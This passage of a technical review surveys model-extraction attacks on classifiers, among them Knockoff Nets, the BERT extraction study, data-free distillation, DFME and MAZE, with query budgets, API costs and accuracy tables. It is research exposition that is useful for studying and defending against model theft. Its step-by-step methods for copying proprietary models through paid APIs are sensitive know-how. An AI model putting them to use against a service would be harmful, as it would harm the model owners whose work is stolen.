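Another rule is to choose pictures close to the substitute's decision boundary. The DeepFool algorithm estimates the smallest change to each picture that would make the substitute switch classes, and the attacker sends the unaltered pictures that need the least change. Pal and colleagues combined this rule with K-center by shortlisting pictures near the boundary and then choosing a varied subset. The combination gave the best result in 8 of their 15 image experiments.

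The table shows agreement with the victim on test images. "Best rule" means whichever rule did best in that setting.

| Victim's task | 100,000 noise images | 10,000 random pictures | 10,000, best rule | 10,000, best rule, soft labels | 30,000, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 63.8% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Traffic signs | 45.5% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 86.9% | 86.7% |

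Selection improved results by at most 5 points with 10,000 queries. Soft labels helped more, about as much as tripling the number of queries.

Generated images should be judged against these results and against photographs that anyone can download. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MAZE and DFME, two later attacks that generate their own images, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a standard attack, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

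### Random words sent to BERT

Random text proved much more useful than random pixels. Pal and colleagues had already found some evidence of this. Using strings of random words as queries, they trained a copy that agreed 75.8% of the time with a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, though their copy of a news-topic classifier agreed with the original only 35.5% of the time.

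In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked models built on BERT, a public language model trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Developers typically turn BERT into a classifier by adding one new layer and fine-tuning, which means training the whole network further on labelled examples. In the main experiments, the victim and the substitute both started from the same public model, BERT-large. The attacker had none of the victim's data.

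They copied models for four tasks. In SST2, the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. In MNLI, it labels whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In SQuAD, it picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and in BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. SQuAD isn't a classification task, and its score, F1, measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one.

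| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Random words | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not reported | 72.7% |

With random words as queries, agreement was 92.8% on SST2, 80.4% on MNLI and 78.1 F1 on SQuAD. On BoolQ, the cheap copy had learned little beyond always giving the more common answer, which scores 62.1%. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services, since Google didn't sell models for most of these tasks.

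The random queries did require some knowledge of the task. For SST2, the attacker draws words at random from the 10,000 most common in a collection of Wikipedia articles. For MNLI, the attacker makes a first sentence the same way, then copies it and replaces three words to get the second. For SQuAD, the attacker draws a paragraph according to word frequencies and builds a question from words in the paragraph, with an opening such as "what" and a question mark at the end. The Wikipedia queries use real sentences or paragraphs but nonsense questions. (Later attackers had language models write the queries.)

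These recipes matter because they change the mix of labels the victim returns, which is also why noise failed on images. When Krishna and colleagues paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences for MNLI, the victim almost never predicted entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from the other, and the copy scored 52.0%. When they made the second sentence by shuffling the first, the victim usually predicted entailment, and the copy scored 56.1%. Replacing three words instead gave a better mix of labels, and the score rose to 76.0%.

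Real text was much more efficient than random words. With a tenth of the queries, the SST2 copy scored 89.6% using Wikipedia and 75.9% using random words. On SQuAD, the attacker needed ten times as many random-word queries to match the Wikipedia result.

### Why nonsense is enough

The victims' answers to nonsense were partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed. The victims' answers overlapped by 90.4 F1 on average on real test questions, but by only 41.2 on random queries. Queries on which the victims agreed made better training data, even though these queries made little sense to people. Three volunteers gave the victims' exact answer to 22% of the random questions on which all five victims agreed, whereas they answered 77% of real questions correctly.

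Pre-training explains much of how a model can learn from such material. The substitute starts with weights that already turn English text into useful features, and only the new layer starts from scratch. The queries therefore only have to supply enough information about how the victim uses those features for its task.

Krishna and colleagues tested this with QANet, a question-answering network with 1.3 million randomly initialised weights. It used pre-trained vectors for individual words but had no pre-training on how words combine. Trained on the victim's answers to real SQuAD questions, QANet reached 79.5 F1, so it could learn the task. Its score fell by 20.6 points to 58.9 with Wikipedia queries, and by 23.6 points to 55.9 with random words. BERT's score fell by 4.5 and 11.5 points respectively. Without the word vectors, QANet reached only 43.2 with random words.

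The attacker didn't need to start from the same public model as the victim. A substitute built on XLNet, a stronger language model, copied a BERT victim better than a substitute built on BERT did, with 89.2 F1 against 86.1 on Wikipedia queries and 80.9 against 79.1 on random words. Using the same model still gave some advantage. When the attacker used BERT-base, the smaller BERT, the MNLI copy scored 75.7% if the victim also used BERT-base and 72.5% if it used BERT-large, even though BERT-large is the stronger model.

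### Were the conditions too generous?

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, questioned whether Knockoff Nets would work under realistic conditions. The attack assumes that the attacker has unlimited varied photographs and receives a probability for every class, and both the victim and substitute models start from pre-trained networks. They first reproduced the attack under these assumptions, with relative accuracy between 75% and 97% on five victims, and then changed the conditions.

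When the victim was a traffic-sign classifier built on a pre-trained network, the copy scored 94.8%, compared with the victim's 98.1%. When the victim was a five-layer classifier trained from scratch, the copy scored 54.5%, compared with the victim's 91.5%. On CIFAR-10, switching to a victim trained from scratch reduced the copy's accuracy from 88.2% to 61.4%. Atli and colleagues attribute this partly to the mismatch between the two architectures, but a mismatch reduced accuracy much less when both networks were pre-trained. In that case, the copy still scored 90.1% on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10.

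Hard labels reduced the copy's accuracy most when the victim had many classes. In a separate set of runs, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 41.9% on 256 kinds of object and from 54.8% to 18.0% on 200 bird species. Atli and colleagues describe the loss on their other victims as low or zero. That fits the traffic signs, where accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.6%, but not CIFAR-10, where it fell from 71.1% to 53.6%. Accuracy also depended on which photographs the attacker sent. When the attacker sent only retinal scans to the other four victims, the copies scored between 3.9% and 41.9%.

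Atli and colleagues argued that prediction services could still be vulnerable, because a realistic attacker would know what the victim model does and could collect suitable unlabelled images. Using these images would make the attack more effective and harder to detect. They didn't test this argument, but the 2023 attack on Clarifai, which relied on such images, supports it.

Other experiments partly answer the objection. Pal and colleagues pre-trained neither the victims nor the substitutes in their image experiments. In 2019 they tested traffic-sign classifiers of three sizes, pairing victims and substitutes in every combination. With hard labels and 100,000 ImageNet pictures, agreement was at least 80.9% for every pair. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, but the contrast with 54.5% suggests that ImageNet pictures can work against a victim trained from scratch if the substitute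 is a similar kind of network.

There is also good evidence that hard labels can be enough when there are few classes. Correia-Silva and colleagues used only hard labels, though they needed millions of images. Krishna and colleagues found that switching to hard labels with Wikipedia queries lowered scores by at most 0.8 points on SST2, MNLI and BoolQ, which have two or three classes each. None of these experiments combined hard labels with hundreds of classes, so they aren't evidence against the result on bird species.

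## Distillation without the training data, 2017 to 2020

While some researchers were sending unrelated photographs and random text to victim models, others were learning to create training images from a network itself, in order to compress the network rather than steal it. A company that has trained a large image classifier might, for instance, want a version small enough for a phone. Ordinary distillation would reuse the training images, but the people compressing the network may not have them. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, list four reasons: privacy, ownership, size and transience. Facebook, for example, trained its DeepFace network on four million confidential photographs of users. Micaelli and Storkey add that private data, such as medical scans, tends to be hard to replace with something similar.

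Unlike an outside attacker, someone compressing a network can read the teacher's weights, calculate its gradients and see each layer's activations, the values its units produce for an input. The methods below all use some of this access.

### Rebuilding images from a record

Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that owners record a summary of the network's activations on the training images and publish it with the network. Anyone who wants to compress the network then starts from random noise and follows the teacher's gradients to an image whose activations match the record:

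$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|\phi(x)-\phi_0\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the teacher's activations on image $x$, and $\phi_0$ is a target taken from the record. Repeating this gives a set of images for training the student.

The simplest record contains only the means and covariances of the last layer's scores. Many different images can produce the same scores, so this record does little to determine what the image should look like. A student trained from it to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) reached 77.30% accuracy. Using statistics for every layer raised this to 85.61%, and using compressed versions of the activations themselves raised it to at most 92.47%. The same student reached 98.91% when trained on the real images.

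The two weaker results are worse than they look, because a student of the same design reached 88.01% when Chen, Wang and colleagues trained it on the teacher's answers to random noise in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019). Pal and colleagues had much less success with noise on digits, but their victim returned only hard labels. The method also requires someone to have recorded the teacher's activations while the data was available. Micaelli and Storkey think that owners who won't release their data are unlikely to release its activations.

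### Working backwards from an answer

Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, needed no record. They chose an output and searched for an image that would make the teacher produce it. To choose realistic outputs, they used the weights in the teacher's last layer, where each class $i$ has its own weight vector $w_i$. Classes that look alike tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the classes' similarity:

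$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}.$$

After rescaling, the similarities for one class set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that sum to 1. A target for "dog" might be 70% dog, 25% cat and almost nothing for aeroplane. For each target $y$, the method alters a noise image until the teacher's output $T(x)$ is close to it:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x H\big(y,\,T(x)\big).$$

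On MNIST, a student trained on 24,000 of these synthetic images reached 98.77% accuracy, against 99.25% for distillation on the real images. The gap was about ten points on clothing images (79.62% against 89.66%) and on CIFAR-10 (69.56% against 80.08%). Nayak and colleagues call their results competitive, which is fair only for the digits. Targets that put all the probability on one class gave consistently worse results, which fits Hinton and colleagues' view that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative.

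Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, combined a target class with a record, and found that most image networks already contain one. Their method, DeepInversion, uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. During training, these layers keep running averages of both statistics. The network therefore stores a summary of its training data at many depths, much like the records that Lopes and colleagues wanted owners to publish. DeepInversion minimises

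$$H\big(y,T(x)\big) + R(x) + \alpha\sum_l \Big(\|\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\|_2 + \|\sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\|_2\Big),$$

where $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the stored mean and variance for layer $l$, $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the values for a batch of synthetic images, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The term $R(x)$ discourages jagged, unnatural pixel patterns.

On CIFAR-10, using the stored statistics raised the student's accuracy from 29.98% to 91.43%, compared with the teacher's 95.42%. DeepInversion also worked on ImageNet, which has much larger images and a thousand classes. A new network of the same design as the teacher, trained on 140,000 synthetic images, reached 73.8%, compared with the teacher's 77.26%.

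That result took 250 passes through the images. After 90 passes and simpler training, the student reached 68.0%, while a student trained for equally long on 127,000 ordinary photographs from another public collection reached 72.3%. Downloading photographs would also have taken less computation, since creating 215,000 images took 2,800 GPU hours, or about 260 with a faster version of the method.

DeepInversion depends on batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers don't use. *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) adapts inversion to them, and *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) proposes data-free distillation for any architecture.

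### Training a generator instead

Chen and colleagues avoided searching for each image separately by training a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. Generators usually learn by trying to fool a second network, which trains on real images to spot fakes. Chen and colleagues had no real images, so they used the teacher as a fixed judge. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the teacher gives class $j$ on generated image $i$, their generator minimises

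$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln \max_j p_{ij} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \|f_i\|_1 \;+\; \beta\sum_j \bar p_j \ln \bar p_j .$$

The first term rewards images that the teacher classifies confidently. The second rewards strong activations $f_i$ just before the teacher's last layer, because real images tend to produce them. The third uses the average probability $\bar p_j$ of each class over $n$ images and is lowest when all classes are equally common.

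Neither the first term nor the third is enough without the other. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and two generated images. If the teacher gives both images a 99% probability of being cats, the first term is nearly optimal, but there are no images of dogs. If it gives both images 50% for each class, the third term is optimal, but neither image is a clear example of either class. Both terms are satisfied when the teacher confidently classifies one image as a cat and the other as a dog.

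Chen and colleagues tested the terms on MNIST, where an untrained generator gave a student with 88.01% accuracy:

| Terms used | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | 78.77% |
| Activation only | 15.95% |
| Balance only | 88.14% |
| Confidence and activation | 42.07% |
| Activation and balance | 95.53% |
| Confidence and balance | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

With all three terms, the student reached 92.22% on CIFAR-10 and 74.47% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Distillation on the real images gave 94.34% and 76.87%. Distillation on random noise, which had worked fairly well on digits, gave 14.89% and 1.44%.

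Chen and colleagues' method uses the teacher's activations and gradients to train the generator, so it wouldn't work for someone who can see only the teacher's outputs. They suggest that it suits networks whose architecture and weights are hidden, but this is true only of the student's training, which uses just those outputs.

### Searching for disagreement

None of the losses so far depends on what the student has already learned. A generator could keep producing easy cats long after the student had mastered them. Micaelli and Storkey instead trained their generator to find images on which the student $S$ and the teacher $T$ disagree. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first method of this kind. The two networks being trained have opposite goals:

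$$\min_S \max_G\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big], \qquad D(t,s)=\sum_i t_i\ln\frac{t_i}{s_i}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are identical. If the teacher gives two classes 80% and 20% and the student gives them 30% and 70%, $D$ is 0.53. If the student moves to 75% and 25%, $D$ falls to 0.007. In each round, the generator takes one step to increase $D$, then the student takes ten steps to reduce it on the same images. The generator then has to produce different images to increase $D$ again.

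This objective doesn't require realistic images, and after about a tenth of the training, most of the generator's images looked like meaningless fine patterns. Micaelli and Storkey argue that the generator doesn't get stuck on noise, where the teacher's answers carry little information about real objects, because those answers are too predictable. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 label almost all noise as birds or frogs, so the student soon learns to do the same, and the generator has to find other images. They also tried adding rewards, including ones for varied images and for a confident teacher, but every addition lowered the student's accuracy.

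On house-number digits (SVHN), the student reached 94.06%, compared with 95.88% for distillation on all 73,000 real images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 83.69%, compared with 91.04% for the same small network trained on real labelled images. An optional term that matches the student's activations to the teacher's helped both scores. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about two points lower on average. Two of the three reviewers asked about larger-scale experiments, according to NeurIPS's published reviews (2019).

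The student matched its teacher much more closely near decision boundaries than students distilled on real images did. Micaelli and Storkey altered real test images in small steps until the student switched to a chosen class. At each step, they compared the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave to that class. The average gap was 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on SVHN, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for students distilled on real images.

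An attacker interested in reconnaissance would have reason to prefer the less accurate student, because images altered to mislead it are more likely to mislead the teacher too. But the test didn't limit the total change to each image, so it doesn't show how well small alterations would transfer.

Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, kept the same objective but measured disagreement by the average absolute difference between the two models' outputs instead of the KL divergence. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logits is the difference between the two models' probabilities, so it shrinks as the models converge and gives the generator less to learn from. In the example above, its size for each class falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The gradient of the absolute difference with respect to the outputs stays the same size however small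 the gap.

Yin and colleagues also added a disagreement term to DeepInversion, which raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.43% to 93.26%. With a smaller teacher and student, accuracy rose from 84.16% to 90.78%.

### What still works from outside

The table shows each method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and what it takes from inside the teacher. The accuracies aren't a fair ranking of the methods because the networks differ. For example, Micaelli and Storkey's student had about 0.2 million weights, while Chen and colleagues' had about 11 million.

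| Method | Taken from inside the teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues | Gradients, recorded activations | not tested | not tested |
| Nayak and colleagues | Gradients, last-layer weights | 83.03% | 69.56% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradients, activations | 95.58% | 92.22% |
| Micaelli and Storkey | Gradients, activations (optional) | 94.73% | 83.69% |
| DeepInversion with disagreement | Gradients, stored statistics | 95.42% | 93.26% |

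An attacker who sees only soft labels has none of these things, but can still measure disagreement by comparing the victim's output with the substitute's. Chen and colleagues' confidence and balance terms also use only outputs. The difficulty is in using any of these measures to train a generator. Write $x=G(z)$ for a generated image, $t=T(x)$ and $s=S(x)$ for the two outputs, and $\theta_S$ and $\theta_G$ for the weights of the student and the generator. The two gradients that training needs are

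$$\nabla_{\theta_S}D = \frac{\partial D}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_S}, \qquad
\nabla_{\theta_G}D = \left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial t}\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}.$$

The attacker can compute the student's gradient because they own the student and have the victim's answer $t$. The only unknown in the generator's gradient is $\partial t/\partial x$, which describes how the victim's output responds to each pixel. Leaving this term out is risky. Fang and colleagues argue that the teacher's gradient is indispensable early in training, because a randomly initialised student can't yet guide the generator towards useful images.

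The attacker can estimate the missing part of the gradient by altering an image slightly, querying the victim again and measuring the change in its output. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used this technique, called zeroth-order gradient estimation, to turn the disagreement objective into an attack. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) applies zeroth-order methods to data-free distillation.

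Someone who owns the teacher can query it for free, but an attacker has to pay. Micaelli and Storkey's training on CIFAR-10 ran for 80,000 rounds, each with a new batch of images. At 100 images per batch, that would be 8 million queries, which would cost $9,600 at Clarifai's 2023 price, not counting the extra queries needed to estimate gradients.

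## Training a generator through a black box, 2020 and 2021

The simplest way to train a generator without the victim's gradient is to leave out the part of the calculation that needs it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) did this in *DaST*, which they describe as the first attack to train a substitute model for making adversarial examples without any real data.

In DaST, the generator $G$ makes images, the victim classifies them, and the substitute trains to match the answers. The generator has a separate branch for each class $n$, and it minimises

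$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-D} + 0.2\,H\big(n,\,S(G(z,n))\big).$$

Here $D$ is the disagreement between victim and substitute, so the first term falls as they disagree more. The second term is low when the substitute $S$ assigns the image from branch $n$ to class $n$, which pushes the generator to cover every class. The victim's output would indicate the class better, but using it would require the victim's gradient. The first term also depends on the victim, and Zhou and colleagues give no method for estimating the victim's gradient, so the generator can learn only from the gradient of $D$ through the substitute.

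This worked on handwritten digits, where the substitute reached 97.82% task accuracy with soft labels and 83.95% with hard labels. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give 10%, it reached only 25.15% and 20.35%.

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to fool the victim, which doesn't require an accurate copy. On CIFAR-10, the victim misclassified 59.71% of the images they altered using the substitute, and 59.18% of those altered using a network trained on the victim's own training images. The rate depended heavily on the substitute's architecture: it was 31.70% with one and 93.13% with another that closely resembled the victim's. They also used 20 million hard-label queries to attack a digit classifier from a Microsoft Azure tutorial, and it misclassified 98.35% of the altered images.

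Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *SCME* that DaST's images are too similar within each class and that a half-trained substitute guides the generator poorly. When they limited attacks on CIFAR-10 to 100,000 queries, DaST's altered images fooled the victim 34.75% of the time. Knockoff Nets, which sends real photographs, succeeded only 31.98% of the time under the same limit, so the small budget probably explains much of the drop in DaST's success rate.

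### Estimating the missing gradient

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong and colleagues, whose attack is called DFME, worked out at about the same time how to estimate the victim's part of the gradient from queries. Both attacks use the disagreement game from data-free distillation, with the victim as the teacher and the substitute as the student. Their disagreement on an image is written $\mathcal{L}$ below. MAZE repeats three steps until the query budget runs out:

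1. The generator makes a batch of 128 images. The attacker estimates how the disagreement responds to each pixel, and the generator takes one training step to increase it.
2. The generator makes five new batches. The victim classifies them, and the substitute takes one step on each batch to reduce the disagreement.
3. The substitute takes ten more steps on images and answers saved from earlier rounds.

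The third step needs no queries and stops the substitute from forgetting what it learned earlier. It raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. DFME uses only the first two steps, with batches of 256.

The generator has millions of weights, so estimating a gradient for all of them would take too many queries. Both attacks instead estimate the gradient with respect to the image, which on CIFAR-10 has only 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The attacker owns the generator, so backpropagation can turn this into a gradient for its weights.

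The estimate uses forward differences. The attacker moves the image a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the victim again, and measures the change in disagreement. With $m$ directions and an image of $d$ numbers, the estimate is

$$\hat\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ has length 1, and both attacks set $\epsilon$ to 0.001. The fraction is the slope of the disagreement along $u_i$. The factor $d$ is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length.

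Suppose an image consists of two numbers and the true gradient is (3, 1). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 2.6, so the estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.12, 4.16), whose second number is much too large. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) the slope is −1.8, so the estimate is (2.88, −2.16). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the true gradient.

By the same reasoning, an exact gradient on CIFAR-10 would take 3,072 directions, or 3,073 queries per image including one for the unaltered image. A batch of 128 images would use 393,344 queries, and a budget of 30 million queries would run out after 76 generator updates. MAZE therefore uses ten directions, and DFME uses one.

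These estimates are very inaccurate. In 3,072 dimensions, an estimate from one random direction is typically about 89 degrees away from the true gradient, and one from ten directions about 87 degrees away. But if the step is small enough, the error is always less than 90 degrees, because a negative slope reverses the direction. Each estimate therefore points at least slightly towards greater disagreement. To test whether this matters, Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, and the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%.

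Perturbing an image can push its pixels outside the range that the victim accepts. Both attacks avoid this by perturbing the inputs to the generator's final function instead, which maps every number into that range.

### The bill for 20 million queries

For each image in a generator update, the attacker sends the original and $m$ altered versions, so an update with a batch of $B$ images uses $B(m+1)$ queries. A substitute update uses $B$ queries, and both attacks make five substitute updates per round.

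| | MAZE | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| Images per batch, $B$ | 128 | 256 |
| Random directions, $m$ | 10 | 1 |
| Queries for one generator update, $B(m+1)$ | 1,408 | 512 |
| Queries for five substitute updates, $5B$ | 640 | 1,280 |
| Queries per round | 2,048 | 1,792 |
| Rounds that 20 million queries allow | about 9,800 | about 11,200 |

The total is so large because the attacks run for thousands of rounds and query the victim with new images each time. In an attack with 20 million queries, DFME's substitute trains on about 14 million different images. The victim's own training on CIFAR-10 took a similar amount of work but went through the same 50,000 images 200 times.

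Oracle charges $0.25 per thousand images for classification, so 20 million queries would cost $5,000. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists $4.50 per thousand images up to five million a month and $1.80 after that, so the same queries would cost about $49,500 if made in a single month. In *DisGUIDE*, Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) put the cost at up to $100,000 and point out that this defeats the purpose of stealing the model. The queries would also take 23 days at ten per second, roughly the speed at which Amazon's service answered Tramèr and colleagues in 2016.

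These figures hold only if the attack works the first time. Truong and colleagues didn't count the queries they spent on tuning, and they report early signs that accuracy is sensitive to the settings. An attacker could avoid some tuning queries to the victim by tuning on their own model, if settings that work there also work on the victim.

Using fewer directions leaves more of the budget for the substitute, but makes the generator's training less accurate. Kariyappa and colleagues found that ten directions worked better than one or five on CIFAR-10, though fewer were better on easier tasks. Truong and colleagues, by contrast, found that DFME needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one direction, and 20 million with ten.

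### DFME's loss and the recovery of logits

The difference may come partly from the loss. MAZE measures disagreement by the KL divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the substitute approaches the victim. Truong and colleagues followed Fang and colleagues in using absolute differences (the L1 loss), which they apply to the logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i - s_i| ,$$

where $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the victim's and substitute's logits for class $i$, and $K$ is the number of classes. Changing from the KL divergence to this loss raised DFME's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.7% to 95.2% on house numbers (SVHN).

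The victim returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits. The softmax function makes the logarithm of each probability equal to its logit minus a constant, $\ln \sum_j e^{v_j}$. The constant is the same for every class but changes from image to image. Truong and colleagues found that the mean of a trained network's logits is very close to zero, so subtracting the mean log-probability removes the constant:

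$$v_i^* = \ln p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j .$$

For example, logits of 4, −1 and −3 give probabilities of 0.9924, 0.0067 and 0.0009. Their logarithms are −0.008, −5.008 and −7.008, with a mean of −4.008. Subtracting the mean gives back 4, −1 and −3.

On three kinds of network, the recovered logits were off by about 0.00002 or less on average, while uncorrected log-probabilities were off by 3.9 to 5.0. Using the uncorrected values reduced the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 73.2%, probably because it had to reproduce an offset that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the classification. On house numbers, accuracy fell only to 94.4%.

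The method needs precise probabilities for every class. If the victim in the example rounded its answers to two decimals, the third probability would be zero and its logarithm undefined. Rounding could also hide the effect of moving an image by 0.001.

### How accurate the copies were

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim | Substitute | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 30 million | 91.04% | 82.9% | 91% |
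| MAZE | House numbers | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% | 99% |
| MAZE | Traffic signs | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% | 91% |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 97% |
| DFME | House numbers | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 99% |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 92% |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% | 94% |

The house-number results are the least impressive, because Truong and colleagues also got a copy with 84.1% accuracy by sending random noise. On CIFAR-10, noise produced copies no better than guessing, so the generator clearly helped. Every victim in the table takes images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528 numbers, so an estimate from one or ten directions would be even less accurate. DFME later failed against classifiers adapted with LoRA.

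Kariyappa and colleagues say that MAZE outperforms Knockoff Nets, but their comparison gave MAZE about 500 times as many queries. Knockoff Nets sent only the training images from one other dataset, at most 60,000, and still did slightly better than MAZE on traffic signs, with 89.86%. It did much worse on clothing, with 47.26%, but its queries there were handwritten digits.

The choice of photographs makes a big difference to the copy's accuracy. Truong and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with at most 50,000 images from other collections. Images from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for DFME, which used 20 million queries. Images of house numbers gave 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. An attacker with suitable photographs would therefore have little reason to use DFME. Truong and colleagues suggest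 making a rough copy with whatever images are available, then improving it with generated ones.

Kariyappa and colleagues reduced the number of queries MAZE needs by dropping the data-free requirement. They gave it 100 of the victim's training images and added a second network that rewarded the generator for making similar ones. The number of queries needed for 90% relative accuracy fell from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on traffic signs.

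### The disputed MAZE result

Truong and colleagues also reimplemented MAZE from its published description because Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. The reimplementation reached 45.6% on CIFAR-10, about half the 89.85% that Kariyappa and colleagues reported.

Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries instead of 30 million, which explains part of the gap. In Kariyappa and colleagues' own results, MAZE had less than 90% relative accuracy at 20 million queries, which means a task accuracy under about 83%. The victims and substitutes also had different architectures. The KL divergence can't be the whole explanation, because DFME reached 76.7% with it. The settings that Truong and colleagues had to guess may have mattered more, though nothing in either paper settles this.

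Truong and colleagues also say that DFME's accuracy exceeds the published figure for MAZE. With 30 million queries each, DFME reached 89.9% and MAZE 89.85%, but MAZE's accuracy was higher relative to its victim's because that victim was weaker. The evidence that DFME is the better attack therefore comes mainly from the rerun.

### What the missing gradient costs

MAZE and DFME have to estimate the victim's gradient. Some services explain each prediction with a map computed from that gradient, and MEGEX, a 2021 attack by Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, uses such explanations to train a generator.

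*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries and 91.61% with 20 million. A rerun of DFME for the same comparison needed 20 million queries to reach about 81%. At Oracle's price, returning the gradient would reduce the bill for that accuracy from $5,000 to $625. The rerun scored seven points below the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues had reported for DFME with 20 million queries, another sign that these attacks are hard to reproduce exactly.

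Most of the saving must come from better training of the generator. DFME spends only two-sevenths of its queries on generator updates, so removing those queries would not account for an eightfold saving. If MEGEX otherwise trained in a similar way, the size of the saving suggests that accurate gradients helped its generator produce much more useful images.

Kariyappa and colleagues found a smaller effect when they gave MAZE the victim's true gradient. Accuracy rose by 3.8% on average with budgets of 1.25 million to 20 million queries, and hardly at all with 30 million. But their test compares accuracy at a fixed budget, and when accuracy is rising slowly, even a small gain can take millions more queries. MAZE also had less to gain from the true gradient because it already averages over ten directions to estimate it.

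Services often process the gradient to make the map easier to read, for example by averaging it over several noisy copies of the image. Oksuz and colleagues reported that MEGEX still worked with processed gradients on images of clothing and house numbers, but less well on CIFAR-10. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) likewise found, in a follow-up also called *MEGEX*, that harder classification tasks require more exact gradients.

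Later work showed that an attacker can also succeed without the victim's gradient. Rosenthal and colleagues train two substitutes on the same answers, starting from different random weights, and the generator looks for images on which the two disagree. At least one substitute must differ from the victim on such an image, so the image is useful for training. Because the attacker owns both substitutes, they can compute every gradient the generator needs without querying the victim. With soft labels and 20 million queries, this attack reached 94.02% on CIFAR-10. The lack of the victim's gradient therefore can't fully explain why DaST did so badly.

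### Searching a generator trained on other images

Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, avoid the gradient problem in another way. They first train a generator on a public collection of images, without querying the victim, and then leave it unchanged. The attack searches the generator's inputs, which are lists of random numbers, for ones that produce images the victim classifies confidently:

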